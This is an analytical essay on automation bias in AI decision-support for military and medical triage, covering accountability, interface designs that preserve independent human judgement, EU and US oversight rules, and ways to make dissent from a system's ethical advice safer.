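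Military doctrine is strict about commanders' responsibility. Filler compares a commander who uses AI to a ship's captain who is asleep when her ship hits another. The Navy still holds the captain responsible, because she was in charge of preparing the crew to act well without her. He thinks software cannot take over that responsibility, and he fears that commanders will use confidence scores and approval steps as "moral insulation", so that a decision to kill feels like a technical result. The rule establishes who should be blamed, but a commander who expects an inquiry to be gentler on those who followed the system still has a reason to follow it.

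Accountability can also make people check the machine more carefully. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission with an automated aid. This is encouraging for flight decks, where an instructor can compare the pilot's response with the gauges.

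A medical service cannot hold the medic accountable for accuracy when there is no agreed right answer. It could instead ask whether she checked both casualties and can explain her choice. If it asks why her decisions differ from the tablet's, she has a reason to agree with the tablet. A monthly report that ranks medics by how often they override the tablet would give them the same reason, even if no commander intended this.

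A person who disagrees with a machine may be blamed less if a record shows that they took care. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's finding in view, 74.7% sided with the patient. The share was 52.9% when the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI and then again with it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that a team from Penn State, Brown and Seton Hall published research on the same issue in *Nature Health* in March 2026.

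The drop of about 22 points is large, even though the radiologist was equally wrong in both versions. Participants may have respected a judgement the radiologist had formed independently. They may also have thought that someone who looks twice is more careful than someone who looks once, whatever the order. A version where the radiologist read the scan twice, both times with the AI's finding in view, would separate these explanations.

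Neither explanation requires an agreed right answer, so the protection could extend to contested questions. If the medic had recorded "private, he gains more from it" before the tablet recommended the sergeant, an investigator could see that she hadn't invented her reason afterwards. Filler similarly argues that audit trails supply evidence for holding a commander to account. The same evidence can help a commander who thought hard and disagreed with the recommendation. But a log that contains only the recommendation and the final choice would mostly help the accuser.

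### The untested fear of seeming unethical

Fear of being sued is different from fear of seeming unethical. A medic could be certain that no court would hold her liable and still worry that colleagues will think she abandoned a patient. No experiment appears to have tested whether people follow a machine's ethical recommendation because they fear seeming unethical if they refuse.

Some evidence suggests that fear of blame isn't needed to explain why people follow moral advice. In their 2021 experiments, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl told participants that nobody would learn whether they had followed the algorithms' advice, and it still influenced them. Worry about other people's opinions is unlikely to have caused this, although some participants may have wanted to think well of themselves.

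The military cadets who wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals evidently felt free to say so, but they were answering researchers about an imaginary war. A lieutenant who has to say the same thing to a colonel about software the colonel chose has more to lose.

Albright quotes a school therapist who imagined software rating someone as high risk, "and you're just going to let them go?" This remark is the closest thing to a report of the fear of blame. Albright uses it as an example of worry about liability, but it could equally express worry about looking callous, and one remark can't show which worry would change a therapist's decision.

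Research on speaking up at work mostly concerns junior staff who challenge a senior colleague. Its findings may not apply well to software, which can't resent a challenge, although the manager who bought it could resent one. Staff might find it easier to disagree with software than with a surgeon, or harder if everyone assumes that pride and fatigue don't affect the software's judgement.

The conclusion that an ethical label makes dissent harder is an inference from evidence that mock jurors penalise doctors who reject correct advice, that official recommendations change decisions, and that people respond to the blame they expect. Each finding comes from a setting without an ethical label, and most concern questions that a later fact could answer.

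### An "ethical assistant" and a "planning tool"

If the inference is right, people would behave differently with two systems that differ only in name. Suppose the same software, with the same weights, recommends treating the sergeant. Under one name, the screen reads "planning tool: suggested priority, sergeant", and if a medic disagrees, the log records "medic changed plan". Under the other, the screen reads "ethical assistant: recommended action, treat sergeant", and the log records "medic overrode ethical recommendation". She has done the same thing for the same reason, but an officer who skims the second log might think she should be reprimanded.

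People may not look for value judgements in output that is labelled a plan. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a British case study made in collaboration with Dstl, describes a system that recommends strategic and tactical decisions to commanders. The study recommends that developers build the system to flag ethical concerns, show its uncertainties and offer alternative courses of action. It also recommends that the armed forces encourage critical evaluation of the system's recommendations while keeping the commander accountable. These are sensible ways to make the value choices in a plan visible. But the system would also free up several staff officer posts, and staff officers are best placed to tell a commander that a plan is wrong.

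An ethical label can also help a dissenter. If the commander wants to destroy a power station and Robinson's assistant flags the effect on hospitals, a junior officer who already had doubts can ask him about the warning without accusing him of anything. The danger is greater when there is no flag, because others may treat the plan as ethically cleared. An officer who still objects then has to explain why she sees a problem that the assistant didn't flag. Treating a missing flag as clearance resembles the omission errors of automation bias.

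Whether the label helps or hinders therefore depends partly on whether the software raises concerns or makes recommendations. Robinson's design, which raises concerns about people's plans, seems less likely to silence dissent than a tablet that issues a single ethical recommendation. This is a guess about behaviour that an experiment could test.

Researchers could give medics the same triage cases and recommendations, and randomly vary two things: whether the screen calls the advice ethical or planning advice, and whether the medic's commander will see the choice. Invented results might look like this:

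| Label | Overrides when the choice is private | Overrides when the commander sees it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning tool | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| Ethical assistant | 28% | 13% | 15 points |

In this example, the ethical label makes only 2 points of difference when nobody is watching, so it hardly persuades medics that the advice is better. A drop of 5 points under the planning label would be ordinary caution in front of a superior. The further 10 points under the ethical label would be evidence that medics fear how refusing ethical advice will look. Researchers could measure these differences without deciding who should get the tourniquet.

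Researchers would also need to ask commanders how they judge medics who override each system. If commanders judged medics no more harshly for overriding the system labelled ethical, the medics' fear of blame would be unfounded. If commanders did judge them more harshly, a medic who kept quiet would have been right about the risk, and telling her to speak up would be poor advice until the commanders changed.

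## Designs and rules meant to keep human judgement independent

Telling medics to speak up does little good if the screen and the rules both push them to agree with the machine. Designers have proposed changing what operators see and when they see it, and lawmakers have required human oversight. Most trials of the designs used questions with right answers, so applying their results to contested questions requires some inference.

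### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest design has the operator answer before seeing the machine's recommendation. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier trials of this order. It helped people resist wrong recommendations, but one research team found no significant difference in overall accuracy. In studies of radiologists reading X-rays, those who had already committed to an answer used the AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

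Having people decide before they see a machine's advice is one of several designs known as cognitive forcing, which make people think before they can accept the advice. Other versions make the user ask for the recommendation, delay it by 30 seconds, or show the explanation without the recommendation. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. All of these trials used tasks with known right answers.

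Deciding first doesn't stop advice from influencing people on contested questions. The military cadets chose how to divide the deaths before their adviser recommended anything, and nearly half still changed their choice. But a recorded first answer makes the influence visible. If a medic taps "private" and then switches to the sergeant when the tablet recommends him, the medical service can count the switch and ask about it. The tap takes a second or two. The record may also protect a medic who keeps to her first answer, as it did for the radiologist in front of mock jurors. The main weakness is that a medic who knows the advice is coming can tap either option without thinking.

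### Opposed recommendations side by side

A tablet could also show a short argument for each casualty and recommend neither. In the experiments with random advice, people often moved towards whichever recommendation they read, so showing both might cancel the effect. No trial appears to have tested whether showing people opposing moral advice together leaves them closer to the judgement they would have made alone. The cadets received opposite recommendations one after the other, and most of those who had followed the first moved back after the second.

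The experiment by Park and colleagues comes closer, because participants saw three replies to each dilemma that always included both possible decisions. But it measured which adviser people preferred, not what they decided, and two of the three replies always favoured the same side.

Dilemmas with just two opposing sides may also be hard to find. Park and colleagues searched 200 dilemmas for everyday ones in which two clearly opposed values each favoured a different option, and only 18 passed their filters. A triage decision with six relevant attributes could easily have four or five reasonable arguments, so a screen that shows only two would leave some out.

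Fischer and colleagues mention a related proposal, in which the software acts as a devil's advocate and objects to whatever the operator prefers. Research on human groups has found that a devil's advocate improves decisions. Both designs can create false balance, however. For example, if the sergeant is already dead, presenting an equally long argument for giving him the tourniquet wastes time.

### Stating the value weights

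The tablet counts continuity of care as worth 0.15 lives without showing this to the medic, but it could display that number. She could then compare it with her own view, though she may not know what that view is.

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers showed people pairs of patients who needed a kidney and asked them to choose one patient from each pair, then to say which of five strategies best described how they had decided. Most preferred the description in which a person gives each factor a weight and adds up the weights. But when asked about the weights, these participants could only rank them. One said that the transplant's chance of success counted for more than obesity or time on the waiting list, but not how much more. This is one of the few relevant studies of a question without an agreed answer, though it didn't test whether seeing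 a system's weights helps people resist its advice.

The software could ask for less by showing where its advice would change. In the tourniquet case, treating the private gives 1.10 expected survivors and treating the sergeant gives 1.00, plus whatever continuity is worth:

| Value of continuity | Total for the sergeant | Total for the private | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 lives | 1.05 | 1.10 | private |
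| 0.10 lives | 1.10 | 1.10 | tie |
| 0.15 lives | 1.15 | 1.10 | sergeant |

The screen could then recommend the sergeant if staying with the current patient is worth more than a tenth of a life, and the private otherwise. The medic only has to judge whether continuity is worth more or less than that, without giving it a precise weight, which is closer to the rough comparisons that the kidney participants could make. If she thinks it is worth less, she treats the private, and she knows that she and the software disagree about how much continuity matters, not about the wounds.

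However, the tipping point depends on accurate survival estimates. If the private's chance of survival with the tourniquet were 65% instead of 60%, the tipping point would rise by half, from 0.10 to 0.15. A precise-looking number on a screen could also make a guess about values look like a finding. And people may not use the information, since *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* found that giving reasons made little difference to how far people followed advice. Showing the other casualty as a viable choice might work better than giving a reason for choosing the first, but this needs testing.

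### Reflection machines

A reflection machine works alongside a decision-support system. It asks the operator questions about a decision but doesn't recommend anything itself. Fischer and colleagues base their questions partly on the Socratic method, in which a teacher asks students what they mean, what they are assuming, how they know, what would follow and what else they should consider.

Suppose the tablet recommends using the tourniquet on the sergeant and the medic taps "accept". The reflection machine then displays the question "Which of them gains more from the tourniquet?" and she looks again at the survival chances. She may have noticed only that the sergeant was more likely to live, and missed that the tourniquet adds more to the private's chance. If so, she may now change her mind. If she already knew this, she might answer, "The private, but I've started treating the sergeant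 and I won't leave him," in which case she keeps her choice and can now explain it.

Either result would count as a success, because the design aims for a decision that the medic has thought about, whichever casualty she chooses. This makes it well suited to contested questions. For the same reason, it would have to include equally close questioning whether she accepts the tablet's advice or departs from it. Questioning only her overrides would give her another reason not to disagree.

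The reflection machine could itself be biased, and operators could come to trust it too much. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this risk smaller than with a recommendation, because the machine's questions aren't facts that can be right or wrong, and because developers now have better ways to keep a language model on topic. The first reason is not entirely convincing, because a question can steer the medic without containing a false statement. "Which of them gains more?" steers her towards the private, while "Whom were you already treating?" steers her towards the sergeant. Someone has to choose the questions, and varying them at random between cases would at least stop them from always favouring the same value.

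There is little evidence yet on whether reflection machines work. The most relevant finding Fischer and colleagues cite comes from a task with right answers, in which people judged the logic of a statement better when software phrased its explanation as a question, such as whether a headache really implies flu. Fischer and colleagues discussed their own set of questions with two medical and three educational researchers, who thought it useful. They left testing its effects for later. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward Looking Reasoning* (2026), Fischer mentions a planned study but was still struggling to find a suitable decision task for it. The difficulty is understandable, because researchers need a task with an answer key to measure over-reliance, but such a task leaves little room for reflection on values.

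People's own reports don't reliably show whether they thought broadly enough. In *Reflection Before Action* (2025), a study of support for thinking through big personal decisions, most participants welcomed the help, but their questionnaire answers afterwards showed little explicit recognition that their reflections might have been narrow. A medic could similarly enjoy the questions and still consider only the value she started with.

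### Defeaters

A defeater is a signal, built into a decision-support system, that gives the operator a reason to doubt the system's output. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman proposed the idea in 2025, and Jovchevski and colleagues develop it as a remedy for automation bias. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind the recommendation, for example by warning that a scan is blurred. A rebutting defeater supplies evidence for a different conclusion. If the system diagnoses one condition from a scan, a rebutting defeater might display blood results that are more typical of another.

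Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias, because they show the operator the contrary evidence. That makes sense for a diagnosis, but undercutting defeaters look more useful on a contested question. An undercutting defeater such as "No signal from the private's pulse sensor for 90 seconds" is worth knowing whatever the medic values. A rebutting defeater such as "the private gains 10 points more" counts against treating the sergeant only for someone who gives enough weight to saving lives, and no blood test can show that continuity deserves less weight than the software gives it. A developer who decides which rebuttals to display is therefore also deciding which values the medic is prompted to reconsider.

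Defeaters can also overload people. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that operators who see too many warnings may ignore or click through them, and they leave the right number to further research. They argue for defeaters but report no trial of them.

### Systems that withhold a verdict

The most thorough change is to remove the recommendation. According to research that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action rather than only helping with analysis. In a 1992 engine-fire simulation, 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist told them to, while 25% did so with a traditional checklist.

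Tim Miller has proposed a design called evaluative AI, in which the user picks a possible answer and the software shows the evidence for and against it. Le and colleagues tested a version in two experiments where members of the public judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for it. Another saw that evidence but not the prediction, and a third could see the evidence for and against all three prices. The software measured evidence with a standard formula:

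weight of evidence = log (share of houses in this price range with the feature ÷ share of other houses with it)

Suppose 60% of expensive houses are very well built, compared with 20% of the others. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so good construction is evidence of a high price. If the shares were 10% and 20%, the ratio would be 0.5 and its logarithm negative, so good construction would be evidence against a high price.

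People who saw the evidence for all three prices made better decisions than those who saw a recommendation. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but also slightly less when it was right. When explaining their answers, they cited the evidence more and their own background knowledge less. Withholding the recommendation may therefore shift some of people's reliance to the evidence, which someone still has to select.

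The estimates in these experiments could be checked because houses have prices. The formula could help a medic judge whether an artery is cut, but no set of past cases shows how often "the sergeant should have it" turned out to be true. On the value question of who should have it, a system that withholds a verdict would have to show the survival chances and how long each man has been under treatment, and leave the decision to the medic.

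*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared the two kinds of design with 290 participants. Overall performance was identical, but recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people considered sufficient, which changed the kinds of error they made. This suggests that recommendations can affect people's values even when their accuracy stays the same. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

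In an invented example, two doctors each read 100 scans, half of which show a tumour. One misses 10 tumours and raises 10 false alarms. The other needs less evidence before calling something a tumour, so she misses 5 and raises 15 false alarms. Both are right 80% of the time. How much evidence a doctor should require depends on how bad a missed tumour is compared with a needless biopsy, which is partly a value judgement. If a recommendation leads a doctor to require less evidence, she may act on a different view of that trade-off without deciding to change it, and the change wouldn't show in an accuracy score.

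In a study that Fischer and colleagues cite, showing physicians evidence for and against a diagnosis did little to improve accuracy, but they valued the chance to reflect and felt more confident in their final decisions. Where nobody can measure accuracy, it would be easy to mistake that added confidence for an improvement.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) suggests that in an emergency, a good summary of the available information could help medical staff who have to interpret it quickly, without the loss of agency that recommendations can cause. But emergencies are a difficult case for this design because they are also when a recommendation saves the most time.

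### What the friction costs

All of these designs slow people down somewhat. Suppose a medic has 50 casualties and spends 20 seconds answering a reflection machine's questions about each. That takes nearly 17 minutes, during which someone may bleed to death. Asking about one casualty in five would cut the total to a little over three minutes. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection machines need some time to spare, and don't propose them for decisions that take seconds.

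The most effective cognitive forcing designs in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues were also the ones users liked least, according to 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities. Le and colleagues add that such designs can reduce trust in the system, though this may be a benefit when people trust it too much. Ibrahim and colleagues report that people who enjoy effortful thinking less are more likely to over-rely on AI, so the people who most need these designs may well resent them more than others do.

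Employers also have reasons to object. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that organisations usually adopt AI to work faster, while reflective designs slow people down. A controlled study can allow for the delay, but an employer that measures staff by output may not. Experienced staff may also feel that being questioned implies they aren't competent, and someone has to decide who gets questioned.

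A further objection is that any friction becomes routine. People who have to answer the same question 200 times will probably find a phrase that gets them past it, much as they accept cookie notices without reading them. Jovchevski and colleagues call this concern well founded and say it applies equally to checklists and written justifications. They propose a machine that asks unpredictable follow-up questions and responds to what the user wrote. This might work for a while, but they acknowledge that the user and the machine could eventually adapt to each other and settle into shallow exchanges.

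Asking people moral questions only occasionally also has drawbacks. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) warns that they may be distracted or unmotivated when one comes up.

Doing some of the thinking in advance can reduce both problems. Jovchevski and colleagues describe military designs that assign moral decisions to particular phases of an operation, including the time before it starts. Medics could debate beforehand how much continuity should count and set the tablet accordingly, leaving mainly questions of fact for the field. The kidney study suggests they should discuss pairs of patients rather than numbers. Some would still change their minds when they met real casualties, so the setting would have to be easy to override.

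### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design any AI system the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

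The article also names automation bias, which is unusual for a law. The passage that Fischer and colleagues quote requires that overseers be able to remain aware that people may follow a system's output automatically or too readily. But awareness doesn't always prevent this. Skitka's students knew that their monitoring aid could be wrong, and the medical students in the prescribing experiment had received a similar warning, yet both groups still followed faulty advice. Article 14 doesn't require any particular remedy, such as deciding first or withholding a verdict, although a developer could use these to comply.

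The duty would also be hard to enforce on contested questions. A regulator could check whether hospital staff notice a false pulse reading, but not how often they wrongly accept the system's judgement about continuity.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The high-risk list includes systems for sorting emergency patients. The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so Article 14 could apply to a civilian hospital's triage software but not to triage software used only by army medics.

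### A military rule and an administrative one

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also places duties on the people who design, approve and use these weapons. The wording on judgement is flexible and doesn't specify how long an officer must look at a target, or whether approving the only option on the screen counts as judgement.

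Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, but under some of them a person can still demand that a human intervene. A family whose benefits a computer has stopped could rely on this right, but the directive gives no such right to a civilian who lives near an ammunition depot.

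Article 22 covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so having an official approve every recommendation might seem to avoid the rule. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In effect, the more an institution relies on a score, the harder it is to claim that a human decided. Lawyers can show such reliance without knowing whether the score was right, so the test works even on contested questions.

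Neither rule reserves value judgements for people. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, in which only humans make moral decisions and no autonomous machine behaviour influences the outcome. Read literally, this would forbid software from removing the radio mast from a commander's screen before she saw it. The standard is a proposal for designers, and no army has to follow it.

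### Green's criticism of human oversight

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people generally can't provide the oversight such rules require. Of the 41 policies he examined, some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials be able to override it, and some require meaningful human involvement. In his view, the evidence shows that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that their overrides often make decisions worse or less fair.

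Green also thinks the policies do harm. A government can defend a doubtful system by pointing to the person who checks it, and that person then takes the blame when the system fails. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* describes the same danger for soldiers, who can become scapegoats for a system that did not give them enough time or information to intervene.

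He would shift the burden to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public could review both the justification and the evidence before the system went into use.

One reply is that people's record as overseers is mixed. The judges in Dane County mostly kept to their own decisions, and child welfare hotline staff were less likely to follow scores that the software had miscalculated. Another reply is that performance depends on the design, as the experiments by Le and colleagues suggest. Article 14 is somewhat stronger on this point than the policies Green criticises most, because it makes developers responsible for building systems that people can oversee. But Green asks for evidence that a particular hospital's staff can oversee the system it uses, and neither reply provides it.

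A more basic reply is that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. Someone has to be able to explain to the private's family why he didn't get the tourniquet, and a medic who has weighed the reasons can do that even if software would have made the same choice. This matters more on contested questions, where there may be no error to catch. But it doesn't justify involving an official who approves recommendations without reading them, since that official can't explain the decision.

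Green's demand for evidence is harder to meet when there is no agreed right answer, but a medical service could meet part of it. In training, it could plant faults in 20 cases, such as a frozen screen or a false pulse reading, and count how many its medics notice. If they noticed only four, the service would have a strong reason not to describe them as a safeguard, whatever it thought about continuity of care. It could also ask medics to explain their choices in cases without faults.

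### Making dissent safer

Better screens won't help a medic who is afraid to disagree with the system, so institutions also need to make disagreeing easier. The simplest way is to let operators override the system without asking permission. Kentucky's judges could override the bail recommendation without anyone's approval, and often did, while Allegheny County's hotline staff needed a supervisor's approval to override the system on the highest-scoring calls. These examples don't show how much the approval rule matters, because the staff, the decisions and the risk of blame also differed. A fair test would randomly assign the two rules to staff in the same office.

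When people can freely override a machine's recommendation, prejudice can influence their decisions, as the racial gap in the Kentucky judges' overrides suggests. It therefore makes sense to review overrides after the decision is made, so that the review doesn't delay it.

Institutions can also let people challenge a system without giving their names. One model comes from aviation, where NASA has collected confidential reports of safety incidents from pilots and others since 1976, and removes identifying details before sharing them. These reports mostly concern events that someone can investigate, such as a misread altitude. A version for value disagreements would instead show how many people share an objection. One medic's objection to the weight on continuity is an opinion, but if 40 out of 100 separately make the same objection, the service learns that a large share of its staff disagree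 with the tablet's weighting. Anonymity would offer little protection in a unit with four medics, where everyone could guess who had written the report.

The US State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, lets diplomats object to policy, where the right answer is often contested. Diplomats sign their messages and rely on a ban on reprisals for protection. Signing makes it easier for senior officials to reply, but the channel protects diplomats only as far as they trust the ban.

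The remaining measure is to review agreements as well as overrides. Suppose medics accept the tablet's advice in 900 of 1,000 cases and override it in 100. If the service reviews only the 100 overrides, a medic can avoid review by agreeing. If it instead reviews a random 10% of each group, it still reviews 100 cases, 90 agreements and 10 overrides, but agreeing no longer makes a review less likely.

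The reviewers could also read the facts and the medic's reasons before they learn what the tablet recommended, so that they couldn't hold an override against her. Because they would look closely at only 10 overrides, a slipped sensor that had caused a dozen of the others might go unnoticed for longer. To catch such faults, the service could have engineers check the data behind every override without questioning the medic. Random audits are common in other fields, but no trial appears to have tested whether they make people more willing to reject a machine's ethical advice.
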